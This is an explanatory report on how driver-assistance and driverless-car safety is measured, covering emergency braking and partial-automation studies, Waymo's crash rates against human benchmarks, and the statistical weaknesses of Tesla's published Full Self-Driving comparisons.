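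Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared cars that had these optional systems with the same models without them, in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. Cars with both a collision warning and emergency braking ran into other vehicles 50 percent less often, but other vehicles ran into them 20 percent more often. When cars had only a warning, or braking that worked only at low speed, other vehicles ran into them 12 or 13 percent less often.

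Cicchino measured exposure in insured vehicle years, which count a car driven 20,000 miles a year the same as one driven 5,000. If people who paid for the full system also drove more, other drivers would have hit them more often even if the brakes had no effect. Researchers needed the mileage of individual cars to separate the effect of the brakes from that of extra driving.

MITRE obtained mileage data for PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine manufacturers supplied odometer readings from dealer visits or the cars' data connections for 8.6 million vehicles. Each manufacturer chose one small SUV model and one pickup truck model from model years 2018 to 2023. MITRE estimated each vehicle's mileage at the end of every year and compared crashes per mile.

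Emergency braking reduced striking crashes by 50 percent per mile (47 to 53 percent). Quasi-induced exposure gave a similar estimate for the same vehicles, 48 percent (44 to 51 percent).

Struck crashes were 6 percent less common per mile in vehicles with emergency braking, with an interval from 1 to 10 percent. An analysis that treated each vehicle separately gave a wider interval, from 14 percent fewer to 3 percent more. Struck crashes therefore seem to have fallen or stayed about the same. If they fell, quasi-induced exposure slightly understates the benefit of emergency braking, which is the opposite of the error in the invented example.

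The table applies these results to the vehicles without emergency braking in the mileage study. It also shows what would happen if Cicchino's earlier 20 percent increase applied to them.

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Striking | Struck | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without emergency braking | 22 | 44 | 66 | |
| With it, struck crashes 6% lower | 11 | 42 | 53 | −21% |
| With it, struck crashes 3% higher | 11 | 46 | 57 | −15% |
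| With it, struck crashes 20% higher | 11 | 53 | 64 | −3% |

These vehicles were hit from behind twice as often as they ran into another vehicle, so even a modest percentage increase in crashes in which they were struck would matter. A 20 percent increase would have cancelled nearly all of the benefit, yet quasi-induced exposure would have shown a 58 percent reduction. Based on the mileage figures, emergency braking clearly reduces the total number of these crashes.

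In this check, MITRE could not link miles to the driver's age or sex, or to the weather, so safer drivers may explain some of the differences. Only 44 percent of the crash-involved vehicles in the chosen models had usable mileage, and the results cover just two models from each manufacturer. Cicchino's *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) also used two measures of exposure for pickups, and PARTS cites research on pickups that likewise found fewer crashes in which vehicles with emergency braking were struck.

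*False braking* is the most obvious way for emergency braking to cause a crash. The system mistakes something harmless, such as a shadow or an overhead sign, for an obstacle and brakes hard. Police reports don't show whether the system activated, so researchers cannot separate these crashes from those in which the car stopped for a real hazard. The mileage study can only put a limit on how many there might be. Even at the unfavourable end of the wider interval, the net increase in struck crashes would be a little over one per 100 million miles, compared with about 11 striking crashes prevented.

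That limit applies to the net effect on two-vehicle crashes. False braking could cause some crashes while earlier warnings prevent others by letting drivers slow down more gently. PARTS also leaves out collisions involving three or more vehicles, so a pile-up that began with false braking would not count. A false stop on an empty road does not appear in crash records, although it may frighten the driver into switching the system off.

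### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

Emergency braking acts briefly when a crash is near. *Partial driving automation* continuously steers and controls speed to keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver supervises. Cars with partial automation usually also have emergency braking, so comparing them with cars that have neither would credit partial automation with the benefit of emergency braking.

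In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) compared insurance claims for vehicles with different combinations of driver assistance features (summarised in Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding partial automation brought no further reduction.

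In BMWs, the warning and emergency braking cut these claims by 13 percent. In cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the reduction was 25 percent. Adding partial automation did not reduce claims further. However, Cicchino found that BMW had fitted a better emergency braking system to the cars with adaptive cruise control. It used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds, while the basic version stopped working above 35 mph. She could not separate the effect of the cruise control from that of the better brakes, so she excluded BMW's rear-end crashes from her own study.

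Insurance claims also mix crashes on all kinds of road, including car parks, where nobody uses partial automation. Cicchino therefore looked at police-reported crashes in 17 states and counted only those on freeways and similar roads that were of a type partial automation might prevent. She compared vehicles that had partial automation with vehicles that lacked it but had emergency braking or lane departure prevention (a form of lane keeping). She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

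As a check, she repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation there, and the automated steering generally doesn't work at such speeds unless the car is following another vehicle. If the system itself prevents crashes, cars with it should crash less often than other cars on freeways but about as often on slow roads.

| Crashes with partial automation, compared with crash avoidance features alone | Freeways and similar roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
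|---|---|---|
| Nissan, running into the vehicle in front | 26% fewer (0% to 45%) | 43% fewer (20% to 59%) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% fewer (0% to 44%) | 31% fewer (7% to 49%) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with driver assistance had fewer freeway crashes than those without it, but the difference was even larger where the system was mostly off, so something else must explain at least part of it. Owners who paid for the option may drive more carefully. Better headlights may also have helped, because the difference in lane departures on freeways was largest in the dark, and Cicchino could not tell which cars had the better lights.

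Dividing the freeway result by the slow-road result does not reliably remove these influences. For rear-end crashes in the Nissan, this gives 0.74 ÷ 0.57 = 1.30, but that is not good evidence that partial automation raised freeway crashes by 30 percent. The mileage figures cover all roads together, and people who drive a lot on freeways may be more likely to buy the system. They would have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drive on them less. The two estimates are also so imprecise that chance could explain the gap between them.

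Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and concluded that people should regard it as a convenience. Her study is too small to rule out an effect, since Nissans with partial automation had only 69 lane departure crashes on freeways. Both manufacturers have since replaced the versions she studied, but research on GM's Super Cruise, a more recent system, also found no meaningful difference in crash risk.

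### Having a feature and using it

All of these studies compare cars by which systems the manufacturer fitted, not by whether the driver used them. The distinction probably matters little for emergency braking, which works in the background and which most drivers presumably leave on. It probably matters more for partial automation, which does nothing until the driver turns it on.

Cicchino describes a trial in which Volvo drivers used partial automation for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their freeway miles, depending on the version. Individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2 to 65 percent. In 28 percent of GM cars with Super Cruise, drivers never used it. In nearly half of the others, drivers used it for less than a tenth of the distance they drove on roads where it was available.

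If crashes are spread evenly over the miles, the difference in crash rates between cars with and without a system is roughly the system's effect while on, multiplied by the share of miles drivers use it. A system that prevented half of all crashes while on, but that drivers used for a fifth of their miles, would reduce total crashes by only 10 percent. Cicchino's study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

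The same calculation gives another reason to doubt the Nissan result. If Nissan owners used the system as little as the Volvo drivers did, even a perfect system could not have prevented more than about 20 percent of freeway crashes, but the cars with the system had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes.

Low use probably affects the lane-keeping results as well. Only about half of drivers leave lane departure prevention switched on, according to research that Cicchino cites. If the drivers who turn it off are otherwise at similar risk, the 5 percent reduction that PARTS found could mean a reduction of about 10 percent while the feature is on.

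Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. A regulator considering whether to require a feature should want the result for all cars that have it, including those whose owners find it annoying and turn it off. An engineer trying to improve the feature needs to know what happens while it is on.

Comparing miles driven with the system on and off can be misleading, because drivers choose when to use it. For example, they use partial automation less on bends, where cars are more likely to run off the road. This problem arises with Tesla's published figures for its supervised system, but mostly not with driverless taxis, because the system does all the driving.

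Partial automation may also cause crashes by making drivers less attentive. Drivers who use it look away from the road more often and for longer, and some studies have found that they do other things more while driving. Comparing equipped and unequipped cars would capture the resulting crashes only if researchers counted the right types. Cicchino's study would miss a crash in which a distracted driver hit a pedestrian. HLDI's claims cover more types of crash, but they would largely miss those in which the equipped car braked unexpectedly and another driver hit it, since the other driver's insurer would usually pay.

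The possible benefit of partial automation is small. In 2021, only 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their miles on those roads, a perfect system could prevent about 3 percent of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents many of those.

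## Driverless taxi crash rates against human benchmarks

Researchers judge a fleet of driverless taxis by comparing its crashes per mile with those of people driving in the same cities. Quasi-induced exposure is less useful here than it was for emergency braking because, as Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo point out, a system that does all the driving could affect any type of crash.

Crash rates for driverless taxis and human drivers are hard to compare because they come from different records. Operators report the taxis' crashes to NHTSA, while the human figures come from police reports, which leave out many minor crashes.

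### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls, but they are also the only national record of driverless crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used these reports to compare Waymo's taxis with human drivers from July 2021 to December 2024.

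The 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents, because companies sent updates and sometimes two companies had to report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. The researchers then removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also removed two that had no usable description, which left 736.

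For most of these crashes, the company had reported contact that an ordinary driver would never have mentioned to the police. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which together made up 22 percent of the total. Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them during driverless operation.

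Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

People: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower. At the human rate, its taxis would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64.

The standard (Poisson) interval for a count of 64 crashes runs from about 49 to 82. Waymo's rate is therefore between 0.99 and 1.64 crashes per million miles, or roughly 60 to 75 percent fewer than human drivers have. The human count is so large that chance hardly affects it.

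More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while the human total includes far more driving in Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the human benchmark from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is still 67 percent below that benchmark, so the mix of cities makes little difference.

### How much depends on what counts as a crash

The choice of which Waymo crashes to count matters far more.

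| Waymo driverless crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares every crash involving a Waymo, however minor, with human crashes that were reported to the police. In California and Texas, drivers generally have to report damage only above $1,000, and many don't report larger amounts either, to protect their insurance premiums. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS's summary of the study, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

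The reasonable-person test is meant to deal with both problems, but it relies on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people report. The study understates Waymo's advantage if people report fewer crashes than the researchers assumed, and overstates it if they report more. The advantage would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they judged too minor to report.

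In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) repeated the judgement with a language model and a written set of rules. The model classed 26.8 percent of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6 percent. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, it would be about 79, and the reduction would be 61 percent.

Both the people and the model had to rely on descriptions the companies wrote. In Jang's data, 18 percent of crashes in which an airbag deployed failed the test because the description never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment, whatever the description said.

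Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against recorded police involvement, such as an investigation. The police were involved in 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" ones and 16 percent of the 577 they dismissed. They concluded that their method, if anything, overcounted the driverless cars' crashes. But 16 percent of 577 is about 92, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. Police may turn up to a minor crash because a driverless car is involved, and may not file a report, but this check still doesn't show that the count was too high.

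In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold at which companies must report a crash, bringing it closer to the threshold for police reports. Researchers should now have fewer trivial reports to read, but a fall in reports after that date will not by itself mean that the cars improved.

### Why the cities differ

The intervals below come from applying the same Poisson calculation to each city's count.

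| | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower (66% to 84% lower) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower (4% to 58% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower (37% to 89% lower) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher (87% lower to 274% higher) |

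Austin's result rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48 percent lower than people's.

Most of the gap between Waymo's crash reductions in Phoenix and San Francisco comes from the difference in human crash rates. If the human rate in San Francisco had been as high as in Phoenix, Waymo's reduction there would have been 66 percent. Arizona's reporting threshold was only $300, which adds minor crashes to the human count in Phoenix. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human figures cover a wider urban area that includes Oakland.

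A county as a whole is probably easier to drive in than the parts of it where driverless taxis operate. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that people driving where a San Francisco driverless service drove after it opened commercially would have crashed over 30 percent more often than the county average.

### Crash types

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
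|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| T-bone or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94% lower) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |
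| Any type, with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |

The first two rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Their human rates are identical because each crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

A cautious robotaxi might brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to hit it, as researchers also worried emergency braking would. Any such effect was too small to raise the overall rate of these crashes much, and the best estimate is that the rate fell.

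The figure for running into other vehicles needs more care, because the researchers took each car's role from the company's description. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle. The language model, given only the descriptions, identified 7 of them. Using the points of contact, Jang found that driverless vehicles ran into others about 0.12 times as often as other vehicles rear-ended them. Waymo's ratio in the table is 2 to 13, or 0.15, so the wording of the descriptions does not seem to have created the result.

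Jang also compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can include every operator. The share of crashes involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. But the mix cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall, and the results mostly reflect Waymo, which had 79 percent of the driverless crashes.

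### Waymo's own figures

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. It divided crashes into eleven types and, as Jang recounts, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than five times as many as in the IIHS study.

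| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported human crashes by removing minor crashes from Waymo's count, whereas Waymo increases the human count. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo multiplies the reported number by 1 ÷ 0.68, or 1.47. Without that correction, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

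The correction is reasonable, but it assumes that a national estimate holds in these cities and that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor injury crashes that Waymo reports. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no correction. If human drivers also leave some of those crashes unreported, both comparisons are slightly unfair to Waymo.

Waymo's taxis had about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Allowing only for random variation, the reduction is between roughly 85 and 99 percent. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count could still rise.

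The choice of area has a larger effect than the correction. Waymo weights each part of a county by its share of the taxis' mileage, which gives a human benchmark in San Francisco of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 before the correction. Teoh and colleagues' figure for the wider San Francisco area is 1.27. Waymo reports that its current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 percent lower than the human rate. Compared with Teoh and colleagues' figure, it would be 47 percent lower.

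Waymo's weighting is closer to what a human baseline should measure, because human drivers would have had to use the same busy streets, but it takes more modelling than the IIHS benchmark. Waymo has published its mileage and the human crash data for small areas, so outside researchers can test the weighting.

In the larger dataset, Waymo's cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark. The slightly higher cyclist crash rate in the IIHS study's earlier data was therefore probably due to chance or to companies reporting very minor contacts.

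Waymo's mix of injury crashes is quite different from that of human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 182), but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was 48 percent below the benchmark, compared with 96 percent below for crashes at intersections. In many of the front-to-rear crashes, another driver presumably hit the taxi from behind, which the taxi can do little to prevent.

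### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, Cruise, IIHS, insurers and universities have agreed on some rules for these comparisons. Scanlon and colleagues set them out in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024. Its fifteen recommendations cover the quality of the comparison, how openly researchers describe it, and what they conclude from it.

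One recommendation is to use the same unit for driverless and human crash rates. An operator counts how many of its vehicles crashed, but official statistics often count crashes, and the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If Teoh and colleagues had compared Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes, the human rate would have dropped from 4.06 to about 2.26 and Waymo's advantage from 68 to 43 percent.

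The checklist also warns against measuring a crash's severity by whether a vehicle was towed. A minor collision can disable a robotaxi's sensors, and the company may then tow a car that a person would have driven home. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

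When the right method is unclear, Scanlon and colleagues advise trying several or choosing the one that makes the automated cars look worse. Counting the "maybe" crashes followed that advice. They also prefer crashes per mile to miles per crash, because miles per crash can hide the size of an improvement. A gain of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when the starting point is 250,000 miles, but cuts it by only a quarter when the starting point is 750,000.

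Following a checklist doesn't make the data independent. Teoh and Kidd, two of the three IIHS researchers, wrote the checklist with Waymo staff, and their own study uses Waymo's mileage and crash reports. That is a reason to want outside audits, though Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to hide a crash rate as high as human drivers'.

### Which human driver to compare with

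Both studies use the average human driver as the benchmark, which is right if robotaxis replace a representative sample of today's driving. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this benchmark does not make the cars "safe".

A sober and attentive driver would be a stricter benchmark. Waymo uses one to test how well its system avoids collisions, but cannot turn it into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober with their eyes on the road, or how many they drive drunk, even though police reports may record that a driver was drunk. To match Waymo in the IIHS study, sober and attentive drivers would have to crash 68 percent less often than average, and whether they do cannot be determined from crash records.

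The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall.

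Emergency braking alone would not close the gap either, because it addresses too few of the crashes that people have. Even if no human-driven car in the IIHS comparison had it, and fitting it to all of them cut their crashes into the vehicle ahead by the 49 percent that PARTS found, the human rate would fall only from 4.06 to about 3.85. Waymo's rate would still be 67 percent lower.

Professional drivers may be the fairest comparison for a driverless taxi, since it most directly replaces them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars with human-driven Uber and other ride-hail cars in San Francisco. It found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as human drivers did. But it included only about a million miles from Waymo's driverless pilot, and Waymo says no public data now cover ride-hail drivers'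 crashes and mileage well enough to repeat the comparison across crash severities.

### Objections and replies

Other operators do not publish enough mileage for a similar study. Cruise had 41 possibly reportable crashes while driverless before it withdrew its cars in 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate without enough mileage data. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo may well have a better record than the rest. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to Waymo and want regulators to require every operator to report its mileage monthly.

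Even Waymo's record covers only some kinds of driving. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, although the speed limit was missing for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Crashes on slower roads tend to be milder, whoever is driving. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for this, but it does not adjust for the time of day.

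The results also average over several years of changing software. Waymo had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in its first 71.1 million miles, and its current figures imply that it had about 46 in the next 200 million. This suggests the newer versions are safer, though changes in method or in where the cars drove may account for some of the difference.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a taxi with nobody inside. Six of those 31 led to an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If unknown outcomes are counted as injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, the reduction in injury crashes was 75 percent. It would have been about 66 percent if crashes with empty taxis had led to injuries as often as crashes with occupied ones. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not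 anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell about as much as injury crashes.

Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so finding none is unsurprising. Waymo still does not report a separate fatality rate, because it has driven too few miles to tell a real difference from chance. Crash rates also exclude other kinds of harm, such as a taxi blocking an ambulance. Waymo leaves out crashes its cars may have contributed to without making contact, because police data would not list such a vehicle either.

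Robotaxis could lower the crash rate per mile but increase the number of miles driven. At the IIHS rates, crashes would rise if robotaxis drove more than about 3.2 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced. Those miles include empty trips between passengers and rides by people who would otherwise have walked or taken the bus. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to grow by over 80 percent for crashes to rise, which it considers unrealistic. If robotaxis replaced all human driving, the true threshold would be more than five times today's mileage. For a small fleet, though, whether crashes rise depends on how many of its trips replace a car journey, which neither study measured.

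## Tesla's published comparisons for supervised self-driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on most kinds of road, while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. In November 2025 Tesla announced that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the average American vehicle. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post critical of the company, reports that a year later Tesla was claiming nine times fewer.

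Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the figures Tesla published in February 2026, which cover all types of road.

| | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | Over 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 2.4 |
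| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Average US vehicle | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 8.0 |

On its methodology page, Tesla argues that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is the "most direct and statistically valid" approach, because the cars belong to one fleet and record crashes in the same way. It says the US average merely reinforces the result. By that argument, the headline figure should be 2.4, from the comparison with manually driven Teslas, but Tesla's headlines use 8, from the comparison with the US average.

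### The national baseline

Tesla counts a major collision when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. For the US average, it divides total national mileage by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. If two cars collide, no such restraint fires, and one is towed away with a bent wheel, both cars count towards the US figure, but a Tesla in the same crash would not be counted as having a major collision.

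This mismatch favours FSD. For much of 2025, Tesla claimed a tenfold advantage for cars using FSD or Autopilot, its older and simpler system. For an investigation published in May, Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, to redo the calculation using airbag crashes, which the federal data also record, for both groups. He found an advantage of about threefold.

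Mismatched definitions can also bias a comparison against Tesla. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared 14 crashes of Tesla's robotaxis with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for human drivers. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) almost instantly. Two of the robotaxi crashes could not have met that threshold because the cars backed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph.

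Teslas are also newer than most cars on US roads. Reuters reports that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes, so part of the benefit attributed to FSD would exist in a new car without it. How much this inflates the ratio is unknown. Teslas with active safety features go 2.6 times as far between major collisions as Teslas without them, but the cars without them are from before 2014 and have different owners and more wear.

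The national comparison also has a bias against Tesla. Tesla's sensors record crashes automatically, while the federal figures omit crashes that nobody reported to the police, and Tesla does not correct for this difference. The effect is probably modest for crashes that needed a tow truck.

### How the advantage falls to 1.8

Using manually driven Teslas as the baseline removes the airbag mismatch and most of the age difference. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made this comparison in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), using what appear to be the highway figures from Tesla's November 2025 report: 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the US average.

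Against the US average: 8.9 ÷ 1.5 = 5.9

Against manually driven Teslas: 8.9 ÷ 5 = 1.8

The 1.5 million figure is an estimate. The federal data don't separate highways the way Tesla does, so Tesla assumed that the gap between highway and other crash rates was the same nationwide as for its own manually driven cars.

Tesla has published more detail in Europe than in the United States. *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence for European approval, separates North American crashes from January to October 2025 by road type. The last column and the totals below come from its counts.

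| | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Manual ÷ FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Arterial roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.5 |

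The manual figures are for cars with active safety features. Highways have the fewest crashes per mile, and drivers use FSD there more than elsewhere, which makes FSD look better in the bottom row. If the manually driven cars had covered the same mix of roads as FSD, their rate would have been 0.39 instead of 0.51, and the ratio would have been 2.0.

According to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles* (2026), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, also claimed a ratio of 2 in July 2026. He said that FSD went twice as many miles between collisions as manual driving.

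### Why 1.8 is not the effect of FSD

Uncontrolled differences in driving conditions are a bigger problem for this comparison than chance. The 95 percent interval for highways runs from 34 to 54 percent fewer major collisions with FSD. But the filing acknowledges that Tesla did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and warns against reading the results as causal estimates.

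Drivers decide when to turn FSD on. Reuters cites research showing that they often avoid driver assistance where traffic is complicated, and Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, which is hard for people too. In both cases, people drive the difficult miles manually.

A difference in driving conditions could make FSD look safer even if it had no effect on safety. Suppose that all cars have 0.1 major collisions per million highway miles in easy conditions and 0.6 in difficult ones. If 5 percent of FSD miles and 25 percent of manual miles are difficult, the overall rates are 0.125 for FSD and 0.225 for manual driving, so FSD appears 1.8 times safer. The real differences in conditions may well be smaller, but nobody outside Tesla can check, and Tesla says it cannot currently separate its fleet's miles by difficulty.

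The owners differ as well. Koopman suggests that people who pay for FSD may be older, drive more carefully or live in places with better roads, which would probably favour FSD by an unknown amount. Cicchino's results for Nissans on slow roads showed that such differences can be large. The cars also differ slightly, because Tesla's filing counts FSD miles only in cars with its newer Hardware 4 computer but includes older models in the manual miles.

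One part of the filing comes closer to a like-for-like comparison, because it covers only lane changes by Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. On highways, there were 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, so the manual rate was about a hundred times higher. Yet FSD only halved the rate of minor collisions on highways overall. FSD may be exceptionally good at changing lanes, but drivers may also make the awkward lane changes themselves or take over when one starts to go wrong.

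### Crashes missing from the count

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a hazard and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. The shorter window favours FSD, but the size of the effect is unknown because Tesla has not published results for other windows.

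Dangerous situations often last longer than five seconds. NHTSA studied 109 crashes involving Autopilot for which it could work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for more than ten. But the drivers in many of these crashes never reacted, so Autopilot may have been on until impact, in which case Tesla's five-second rule would have counted them. A 30-second window, however, can include crashes unrelated to the system. Reporting the result for 5, 10 and 30 seconds would show whether the choice of window matters.

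Tesla's records also miss some crashes entirely, because a car reports its own crash over a mobile connection and a violent enough impact can destroy the transmitter. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. These gaps make Teslas look safer against the US average, because police still record such crashes. In comparisons within Tesla's fleet, the missing crashes would roughly cancel out if they were equally common with and without FSD. They might not be, because NHTSA found that Autopilot crashes were often severe when neither the system nor the driver reacted. No one has published the number of missing crashes, which probably include some of those with the greatest severity weight. Tesla also doesn't count deaths separately, and a car can kill a pedestrian without its airbags firing.

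These omissions could account for the whole advantage only if nearly 1,200 major collisions were missing from Tesla's count. Tesla counted 830 in 4.4 billion miles driven using FSD, and at the manual rate there would have been about 2,000. A smaller number of missing crashes could still cancel what remained of the advantage after a fair adjustment for roads, conditions and owners.

Even an unbiased ratio would measure the safety of drivers and FSD together, because drivers prevent some crashes by taking over. It could not show that FSD drives more safely than a person, or that supervision is unnecessary. Elon Musk nevertheless told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and expected to allow texting at the wheel within a month or two. According to Reuters, Tesla had not allowed it six months later.

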